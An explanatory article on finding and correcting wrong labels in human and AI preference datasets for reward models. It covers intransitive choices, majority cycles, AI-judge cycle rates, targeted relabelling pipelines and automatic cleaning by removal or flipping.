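If each pair has a 20% chance of being mislabelled, about 49 triads in 100 contain at least one wrong label, but only 16 are cyclic. When the true ranking is A, B, C, a single wrong label creates a cycle only if it falls on the A–C pair. If it falls on A–B, the labels describe the consistent ranking B, A, C. Checking only cyclic triads would therefore miss about two-thirds of the wrong labels. It would still be more efficient than checking at random, since 40% of the labels in cyclic triads are wrong, compared with 20% overall.

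Without other evidence about the ranking, the three labels in a cycle are equally likely to be wrong, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Reversing one of them at random would remove the cycle but raise the average number of wrong labels in the triad from 1.2 to 1.4.

Systematic errors may produce no cycles. An annotator who always chooses the longer response is ranking responses by length, which cannot create a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

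### Using cycles instead of repeated questions

Errors produce both changed answers and cycles, so a developer might use cycles to estimate repeat agreement without asking any question twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes measuring an annotator's self-agreement by the share of her triads that are transitive. This takes less time than repeating questions, and an annotator can't score well just by remembering an earlier answer. Amidei does not test this theoretical proposal on real annotators.

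Amidei corrects for chance with the kappa formula. If annotators may declare ties, 13 of the 27 possible combinations of answers are transitive, so the chance level is 48%. If they must pick a winner, 6 of the 8 combinations are transitive and the chance level is 75%, which Amidei considers too high for the measure to be suitable.

That may be too pessimistic. Under the equal-error assumptions above, an annotator with a 20% error rate produces 84% transitive triads and 68% repeat agreement. Corrected for chance, both give a kappa of 0.36. The two kappas match at any error rate because repeat agreement equals one minus twice the cycle rate.

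The high chance level makes the error-rate estimate less precise. If 16 of 100 independent triads were cyclic, the uncertainty range for the error rate would be about 10% to 37%. With 100 repeated pairs and 68% agreement, it would be about 13% to 29%, and the repeated pairs need fewer labels.

A more serious problem is that when errors are not independent, a method can produce few cycles but have low repeat agreement, or the reverse. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a new random ranking on each run and answers every pair accordingly. It never produces a cycle, but its answers differ between runs. Another method could give the same cyclic answers every time. When Pokharel and colleagues asked three AI models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama consistently produced the fewest cycles, while Qwen produced the most stable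 rankings between runs.

Amidei adds that the measure is less appropriate when the criteria are vague. An annotator may choose one sentence for its grammar and another for its fluency, and so produce a cycle even though their judgements on each criterion are stable. Amidei's example of a criterion that is too general is "overall quality", which is close to what annotators judge in many preference datasets.

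### Whether individuals have cyclic preferences

Tversky set out to show that people could have reliable cycles that were not mistakes, and he began with a choice rule that produces them. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two candidates' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates score 120, 123 and 126, and the lower scorers have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because their scores are 6 points apart.

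Tversky tested this with five gambles. The prize fell in small steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary session, and he invited back the eight who showed this pattern. Each judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weeks, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

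Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky judged the violation statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. These figures don't measure how common such preferences are, because Tversky selected people likely to have them. He said he wanted to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions.

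One condition was the spacing of the options. Another 36 students saw three sets of gambles, and 13 of them showed the predicted pattern with the original set. Only 6 showed it with the set whose chances of winning were further apart, and 8 with the set whose prizes were closer together. Choosing by coin toss would produce the pattern in about 5 or 6 of 36 people, so only the original set gives much evidence of the rule.

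In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again picked the people whose earlier choices fitted the rule (15 out of 36) and built new applicant profiles around the differences each of them seemed to ignore. About 31% of their triads were intransitive. His rule predicted 30%, and he estimated that people with transitive underlying preferences but varying choices would have produced about 20%.

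Afterwards, none of these 15 students realised that their choices had been intransitive. A few denied it emphatically and asked to see the record. When shown the contradictions, one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But after Tversky explained the rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to make choices and thought he had probably used it. In the gambling experiment, one participant had described the rule accurately without seeing that it could lead to cycles. So an annotator may endorse each choice and the method behind it, and still dislike the cycle that results.

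Regenwetter and colleagues argue that varying choices need not imply cyclic preferences. They give the example of an adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to her classroom, which is in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, yet she has a consistent ranking on any given day.

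Under this explanation, a person moves between several rankings, and the probability of choosing A over B is the share of the time she spends in a ranking that puts A first. This limits what her choices can look like. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's figures give exactly 1, which is allowed. If another adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time, those figures would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but give 1.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

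An annotator with several rankings may contradict herself often without making errors. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. As its title indicates, preferences can be unstable without being cyclic.

Tversky's first participant seems to exceed the limit. This person chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, and the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one 15% of the time, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, the observed proportions can exceed the limit by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found violations across many human and animal datasets only about as often as chance would produce them.

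In a 1985 reanalysis, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test and found only one of his violations of transitivity significant. A 2005 Bayesian analysis again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of rankings. Ranyard and Taylor report in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, while more recent work has cast doubt on the evidence.

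The reanalysis makes frequent cycles less plausible, but some of its evidence is weak. Regenwetter and colleagues examined 107 datasets pooled across participants and found only four significant violations. Pooling can hide individual cycles. If half the participants preferred A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the other half had the reverse cycle, every pair would split 50–50 and pass the test. Some of the studies also let people revisit and change earlier choices, so the answers were not independent, and the researchers put little weight on these results. Birnbaum and Schmidt's finding that few people repeated a cycle is stronger evidence because it concerns individuals. But all of this evidence comes from choices between simple options, and long chatbot answers give annotators many more features to switch between.

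### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

The adviser's three rankings could also belong to three people. Suppose three annotators compare replies A, B and C to a worried patient. One cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares most about brevity and ranks them B, C, A, and the third cares most about warmth and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic even though each annotator is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

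Reviewing the labels would not remove this cycle, because none of them is wrong. The cycle could still look like noise in a dataset with one label per pair. If a randomly chosen member of the trio judged each pair, the three labels would form a cycle a third of the time, more often than if they were decided by coin tosses. A developer therefore needs to know whether one person gave all three labels before treating a cycle as a sign of error.

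Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. By their definition, a reward model captures a group's preferences if, for every pair, it gives the higher score to the response the majority prefers.

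No scores can represent the cycle above, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Conversely, if there are no cycles or ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will match them. The theorem does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, because it requires only that the scores be in the right order. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triads is enough.

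How often majorities are cyclic depends on how people's rankings vary. If each of three annotators picked one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, the majority preference would be cyclic in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, both for random rankings and for a more general model in which some responses are more popular than others.

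This result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Under random rankings, people share no tastes, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be unrealistic. Their more general model keeps the popularity of every response within fixed limits, so a very large set must contain many almost equally popular responses. A single cycle among hundreds of these responses would satisfy the theorem. A reward model would then have to get at least one majority preference wrong, but it could get nearly all the others right.

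### Why preference datasets rarely show individual cycles

To find a cycle among three responses (a triad), a developer needs one person's labels on all three pairs. A dataset that uses each response in only one comparison has no complete triads, and even one with several responses per prompt may have few. If an annotator judged a random 10% of all possible pairs, she would complete only about one triad in a thousand. Dividing those pairs among several annotators would leave even fewer triads completed by the same person.

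Some interfaces make cycles impossible. An annotator who drags four responses into order supplies six pairwise preferences, which cannot conflict because they come from one ranking. Preferences derived by comparing scores from 1 to 10 cannot form cycles either. Amidei also suggests an interface that skips any pair whose answer follows from earlier ones. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the program records A over C without asking. This saves time but removes the comparison that could have exposed a mistake. A dataset may therefore have no cycles because of its interface rather than because its annotators were consistent.

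Published cycle rates for individual people comparing chatbot answers are hard to find and may not exist. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers sometimes treat such preferences as common anyway. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), for example, mention "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice" in the abstract of *REBEL*, but give no measurement there.

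Some datasets with cycles are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from responses rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It selects sets of three responses in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on whichever criterion completed the cycle. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same source and adds a fourth response that beats the other three on every chosen criterion. These datasets are useful for testing whether a model can learn cycles, but they can't be used to estimate how often people have cyclic preferences, because nobody expressed these cycles as overall preferences.

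### Cycles in the judgements of AI models

Most published cycle rates for comparisons of chatbot answers are for AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) presents a large dataset of human preferences between long answers, but the cycle rates it reports are for AI judges. GPT-4o has a rate of 4.7%, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%.

Other figures look much higher because they count sets of responses that contain a cycle, rather than single triads. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had AI judges compare ten responses to each problem. With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the sets for coding problems and 38% of those for mathematics problems contained at least one cycle. Ten responses form 120 triads, so if cycles occurred independently, a rate below 1% per triad would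 be enough to produce the 64% figure.

Hu and colleagues treat these cycles as noise. Their mathematical analysis assumes that there is one true ordering and that each judgement has some chance of reversing it, so combining several judges and removing the remaining cycles should recover that ordering. Their results offer some support, since removing cycles with one AI model as the judge raised the average score of the selected responses across five benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.0.

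The way cycles cluster also fits this view. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examines AI judgements of 16 summaries for each of 100 documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge, but a small share of documents accounted for most of the cycles. The summaries of these documents typically differed only slightly in quality, which is where errors should be most common. Removing the cycles barely brought the rankings closer to human ratings. For three of the four judges, removing them worked no better than ranking summaries by how often they won.

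Other findings are harder to explain as independent errors around a single ordering. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that AI judges that wrote out their reasoning before comparing responses were more accurate but also more often intransitive. If independent, equally likely errors were the only cause of cycles, the more accurate judges would have produced fewer of them.

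*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the idea more directly by asking language models to choose repeatedly between items in a fixed set. Several competing orderings, each free of cycles, predicted the models' choices better than one ordering with noise. Regenwetter and colleagues proposed the same explanation for people. It would be a mistake to extend it to every AI judge, because the study concerns models' own preferences, where several orderings may each be reasonable, whereas many of the problems that Hu and colleagues used have a correct answer.

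## Choosing which judgements to review and combining the answers

Reviewing labels reduces noise only if the second answers are more accurate than the first, the labels sent for review are more likely than average to be wrong, or the developer combines several answers to the same comparison. If 20% of labels are wrong and annotators judge every pair again with the same error rate, replacing all the old labels with the new ones still leaves 20% wrong, because the new answers introduce as many mistakes as they correct.

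### What a second answer is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much each of these can help. A developer has 1,000 labels, 200 of them wrong. A detection rule flags 60% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones, which is 120 of each. Annotators judge these 240 pairs again without seeing the old labels. Their errors are independent of the earlier ones, and 20% of their new answers, or 48, are wrong. The rule also missed 80 wrong labels, so after the new answers replace the old ones, the dataset has 128 wrong labels, or 12.8%.

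The 20% error rate for the new answers is optimistic, because rules that flag wrong labels also tend to flag hard comparisons. If annotators get 40% of the flagged pairs wrong, 17.6% of the dataset is wrong after the review. At 50% there is no gain, because half of the flagged labels were already wrong. Replacing labels helps only when the new answers are wrong less often than the old ones. In a random sample of 240 labels, only 48 would be wrong, so new answers with a 20% error rate would on average leave the number of wrong labels unchanged.

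Voting can reduce errors without a rule for detecting them. Suppose annotators judge all 1,000 pairs a second time, and give a third answer whenever the first two differ. The majority is wrong if at least two of three answers would be wrong, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 10.4% when e is 20%. Voting therefore removes 96 errors with about 1,320 extra judgements (1,000 second answers and about 320 third ones), whereas the targeted review removed 72 errors with 240.

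Combining the two methods takes fewer judgements. If annotators give two new answers on each flagged pair, and a third when those differ, 10.5% of the dataset's labels end up wrong after about 557 judgements. The old label should not count as a vote on these pairs, since it is right only half the time. Using it as one of the three votes would leave 12.8% of labels wrong, the same as replacing it with a single new answer.

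All of this assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 200 wrong labels come from 400 pairs so close that annotators choose at random, while nobody errs on the other 600. Voting would then leave about 200 labels wrong, because the majority of three random choices is also random. Voting also fails if an annotator makes the same mistake each time. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats repeated answers from one expert as equivalent to answers from several annotators, which would suit projects that cannot afford more people. But it also states that annotator bias and correlated noise affect errors, and both break the equivalence.

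### Rules for choosing pairs

A random audit is the best way to check other selection rules, though it is a poor way to find errors. The developer draws flagged and unflagged pairs at random and has annotators judge them without seeing the old labels or flags. In the example, the new answers would differ from the old labels on 50% of flagged pairs and 26.3% of unflagged ones. Much of that disagreement comes from the reviewers' own errors. If d is the rate of disagreement and e is the reviewers' error rate, the share of old labels that are wrong is (d − e)/(1 − 2e). For the unflagged pairs this gives 10.5%, which matches the 80 errors the rule missed among 760 labels. A developer who reviewed only flagged pairs would not learn about these errors. An audit still misses errors that the reviewers share with the original annotators.

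Checking existing labels for cycles requires no new judgements, but at a 20% error rate it misses about two-thirds of the wrong labels, as the previous section showed. It also requires complete triads, which most preference datasets lack.

Some interfaces record how strongly the annotator preferred the response she chose. The developer can then send the labels with the weakest stated preferences for review. This finds many close calls, on which a second judgement may be little better than the first. It misses confident mistakes, because an annotator who believes a false claim in a fluent response may well rate that response "much better".

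If a dataset records only the choices, the developer can use a reward model to decide which pairs to review. She trains the model on the stored labels, calculates the reward margin for each pair, and reviews the pairs with the lowest margins. A margin near zero means that the model gives the two responses similar scores, and a negative margin means that it scores the rejected response higher.

This rule can fail because the model learned from the same faulty labels. A large network can memorise individual mistakes and give them large positive margins. Training on one half of the data and scoring the other half prevents that, but doesn't help with systematic errors. In an invented example, the longer response is better in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Annotators label the 600 correctly but choose the longer response in half of the 400, so 200 labels are wrong and 800 favour the longer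 response. A reward model that learns to score longer responses higher fits those 800 labels and gives negative margins to the other 200, all of which are correct. Careful human reviewers would find nothing to change in the flagged pairs, and flipping their labels automatically would raise the error rate from 20% to 40%.

Averaging the margins from several reward models makes the result less dependent on random variation in any one training run. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders and averaged their margins. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The label marked the reply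 "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin was −5.86.

To check the margins, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set, which they divided by margin into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the stored label on 95.6% of the pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, most labels in the lowest group were wrong, and most pairs near zero were hard to judge.

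They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved the results. This is only limited evidence that the labels were wrong, because correct labels can produce the same pattern. In the length example above, a model trained on the 200 correct but flagged labels would learn that shorter is better. If the validation labels had the same bias as the full training set, the model would agree with only 20% of them, and with 80% after flipping. The GPT-4 comparison is more convincing because GPT-4 was not trained on these labels for this task, though it may have its own biases.

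Ten models trained on one set of labels share whatever bias the labels contain. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, avoid this by taking votes from six public reward models that were not trained on the dataset under review. Even so, the votes of such models may not be fully independent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on a popular leaderboard used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

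The rate at which an outside reward model disagrees with the stored labels doesn't measure their error rate either. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) applied a reward model to five public preference datasets, and in four of them the model agreed with only 70–80% of the stored choices. Agreement of 75% could mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, or equally that every label is right and the reward model errs on a quarter of the pairs.

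The developer can also have an AI judge compare the two responses, and flag the pair if its choice differs from the stored label. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of the annotators'. In the running example, it would flag 150 of the 200 wrong labels, but also 200 of the 800 right ones. If people then reviewed these 350 pairs with a 20% error rate, 12% of the dataset's labels would be wrong. If the developer simply adopted the judge's answers, 25% would be wrong, up from the original 20%. An AI judge that is less accurate than the annotators can therefore still help choose which pairs to review, although it will not flag errors that it shares with them.

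### RLTHF: people correct an AI model's labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, designed a pipeline in which people check only a small part of a dataset. The first labels come from an AI model rather than from annotators, so people review its judgements and not their own. Each round has four steps, after GPT-4o has labelled every pair according to written criteria:

1. The developer trains a reward model on the current labels and ranks all pairs by reward margin. The curve of ranked margins bends sharply in two places. Pairs before the upper bend, the "elbow", have high margins and are probably correct. Pairs after the lower bend, the "knee", are the least reliable.
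2. The program automatically flips the labels with the most negative margins. The cut-off mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow lies at a margin of 2, flipping starts at −2.
3. People label pairs starting from that cut-off, where the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o less strongly.
4. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated four times by default, with the AI labels that have the higher margins. It leaves out much of the doubtful middle.

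The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter per round. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset. At the start, people also checked a sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure GPT-4o was broadly doing the task correctly. Outside that sample, an error that GPT-4o makes consistently can receive a high margin and never reach a person.

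On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels had an accuracy of 74.7%, and the pipeline raised this to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The researchers also removed parts of the pipeline to see which mattered, this time starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini:

| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
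|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full pipeline | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The automatic steps achieved almost nothing without people, and neither did human labels when the developer mixed them into the old data, even though people had labelled 20% of the quarter of the data being used. The corrections were too few to outweigh the errors still in the training set. This makes it harder to interpret another of the paper's results, that targeted labels on HH-RLHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per label as randomly chosen ones. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the random version only combined human and AI labels, without the repetition and filtering that targeted labels also needed.

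A larger problem is that the experiment simulated its human reviewers with altered labels from the existing datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, flipped every label that it gave a negative margin, and treated the result as the truth. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The simulated reviewer therefore never made a mistake by the experiment's own standard. That standard also favoured the method, because the flipping had already removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to predict. Real reviewers would answer some of the doubtful pairs wrongly, and would probably need to label more than 6–7% of the data to reach the same accuracy.

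### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guide the AI labellers

Liu, Zeng and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets. People checked only a small share of the pairs, and their answers guided the AI models that checked many of the rest.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, an AI model wrote notes on each pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators used these notes to verify a set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the pairs the annotators had verified.

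The program used the reward model's predictions on human-verified pairs to choose which pairs the AI labellers would label next. For each verified pair the model got wrong, the program retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the model got the pair right and gave the correct choice a probability p, the program retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. Several AI models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and the program combined their votes.

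People took no part in the second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a stored label, the label stayed. Otherwise, AI models decided. The researchers also trained a reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a filter. In total, 26 million pairs passed. An error that the reward models shared with the original label could pass unnoticed, as in *RLTHF*.

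Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the first round to see what each component added. Filtering the new pairs with AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which they say may be noise. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the AI models human-verified examples added 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling.

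Another comparison matters more for anyone planning a review, because it varied what the annotators had in front of them:

| Human checking | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| With the AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| With notes, search engine and other tools | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could easily explain the 0.4-point gain from a second look alone. It is much less likely to explain the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure. Annotators who only reread the two responses may have little to add to the original label, whereas those who look things up can correct errors that the first annotator had no way to notice.

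The researchers also flipped the labels of pairs that their checks had rejected and added the relabelled pairs to the training data. The average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Part of this gain may come from the extra data rather than the corrected labels, though adding millions of unchecked pairs had not helped in an earlier test.

### Replacing, voting, keeping a probability or dropping the pair

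Once a label looks doubtful, the developer has to decide what to record. The table shows how different options would affect the 240 flagged pairs in the running example, again assuming that each new answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong.

| Treatment of the flagged pairs | New judgements | Labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 0 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Flip every label | 0 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
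| Drop every pair | 0 | 760 | 10.5% |
| Replace with one new answer | 240 | 1,000 | 12.8% |
| Keep the pair only if the new answer matches | 240 | 880 | 11.8% |
| Take the majority of three new answers | about 557 | 1,000 | 10.5% |

Flipping the flagged labels leaves the number of wrong labels unchanged here, because it corrects 120 labels and makes 120 correct ones wrong. It helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Dropping them lowers the share of wrong labels whenever flagged labels are wrong more often than the rest, which is a much easier condition to meet. But the developer also loses 120 correct labels, likely on harder or more unusual pairs, which may be especially useful for training a reward model.

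A developer can also record the probability that the chosen response is better. With a 20% error rate and no other information, one label makes this probability 80%. Two independent answers that agree raise it to 94%, and two that disagree lower it to 50%. The developer can train a reward model on these probabilities by treating each label as partly a vote for each response. A pair on which the answers split then no longer counts as a firm preference, as it would if the developer had to choose one response. But the 94% is too high if both answers came from someone with a systematic error, and the developer may not know about the error.

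### Automatic cleaning: removal against flipping

Yeh and Li tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data without human review. Five rules for finding doubtful data come in two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. The other three rules only remove data. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets and trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on the results using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained model's answers. The table gives the average scores for four of the eight rules, where higher is better.

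| Rule | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Low reward margin | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
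| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs that most of the six reward models disagreed with gave the best score on every dataset. Across the five rules that had both a removal and a flipping version, removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping failed most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it halved the score even though removing the same pairs raised it.

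The researchers also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained on cleaned and original data, using 200 prompts per dataset. They report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. This measure makes cleaning look better than it is, because two equally good models would score above 50% whenever there were ties. On UltraFeedback, for example, several methods had a win-or-tie rate above 60% but a lower average reward than no cleaning.

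It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing wrong labels. Yeh and Li inspected 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Flipping the label cannot fix such a pair. Keeping only complex prompts, without looking at the labels, also clearly raised the scores on two of the datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark has no verified labels and so cannot measure how many errors a rule finds or how many correct labels it flags.

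These results seem to conflict with the gain from flipped labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. One possible reason is that the Skywork pipeline used human-verified examples and several successive checks, so more than half of the labels it rejected may have been wrong. The studies also measured different things, since Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested reward models whereas Yeh and Li tested a language model's answers. A developer can check whether most of the flagged labels are wrong by having people judge a random sample of the flagged pairs before flipping the rest.

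### Relabelling or buying new comparisons

The money for a second answer could instead pay for a label on a new pair. A rough calculation, again not a published result, can compare the two options. When each label reveals only a little about the scores, a label with error rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a correct one, so the 1,000 labels with 20% errors are worth about 360 correct labels. If the developer can afford 240 more judgements, labelling new pairs raises that figure to about 446, while replacing the flagged labels raises it to about 554.

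But most of the advantage of replacement comes from removing bad labels, which the developer can do without any extra labelling by dropping them. If she labels 240 new pairs and then drops every flagged pair, old and new, the remaining labels are worth about 587. Relabelling is again the better option if the reviewers are more accurate than the original annotators. With a 10% error rate on the flagged pairs, the reviewed dataset would be worth about 627.

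New pairs also have costs beyond the label, since somebody has to find a prompt and generate two responses. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied this trade-off in *Get Another Label?* for ordinary classification data, which online workers could label cheaply. They concluded that once unlabelled items cost something to prepare, even labelling everything several times can give a considerable advantage, though choosing carefully which items to relabel was generally better. In an extended version, *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) note that preparing an item can cost considerably more than labelling it. The balance may be different for chatbot answers, because a language model can write two more responses for a few cents, while a careful annotator may need several minutes to compare them. Relabelling is more attractive where good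 prompts are scarce, as with real questions from patients.

Later work tested whether relabelling is worthwhile even when unlabelled items are plentiful. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated annotators with different error rates on a robot navigation dataset. It compared spending every label on a new example with letting an algorithm also relabel examples. Allowing relabelling gave equal or better model accuracy, and the benefit grew with the annotators' error rate. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) also compares relabelling with labelling new examples on a fixed budget, and relabels the examples whose labels are most likely to be wrong. Simulated annotators don't get tired or keep making the same mistake, so experiments that use them probably overstate the benefit of relabelling.

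### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, propose using unreliable comparisons to correct demonstrations, rather than training on the comparisons themselves. Demonstrations are example answers written by people, and developers usually train a language model on them before preference training. If the demonstrations contain mistakes, the model learns to imitate those mistakes.

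The researchers split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat a memorised mistake. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. If she prefers the new answer, it can replace the old one. The main experiments replace at most 15% of the dataset per round. The researchers then train a new model from scratch on the revised demonstrations and repeat the process.

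In most of the experiments, small language models stood in for unreliable annotators, producing flawed demonstrations and comparisons for larger models on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. In all four settings, correcting demonstrations improved the larger model more than training it on the comparisons with DPO, which brought little or no improvement. DPO worked on the mathematics task when the comparisons were always right. With unreliable comparisons, it needed a strong penalty to keep the model from learning their errors, but this penalty also prevented the large changes needed to correct mistakes learned from the demonstrations.

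The comparisons were still necessary, because performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking which was better. A flawed comparison can do only limited damage in this method, because at worst it replaces one demonstration with a poorer answer.

A smaller study with people had similar results. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker had explained a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and a reviewer replaced this with a correct answer from the model. Over two rounds, correcting demonstrations improved the model faster and more consistently than DPO. Workers accepted fewer replacements in the second round, so the gains may shrink with further rounds. Ye and colleagues did not test training with a separate reward model.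 They also did not have anyone review the comparisons, so it is unclear whether correcting the preference labels first would have made DPO work.

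## What people do when shown their own contradictory choices

A developer who finds a cycle among one annotator's labels can show it to her and ask whether she wants to change anything. Economists and psychologists have run similar experiments since the 1960s, in which they look for contradictions in a person's choices, show her any they find and let her revise. A choice she changes after seeing the conflict may have been a mistake, but she may have had a reason for one she keeps.

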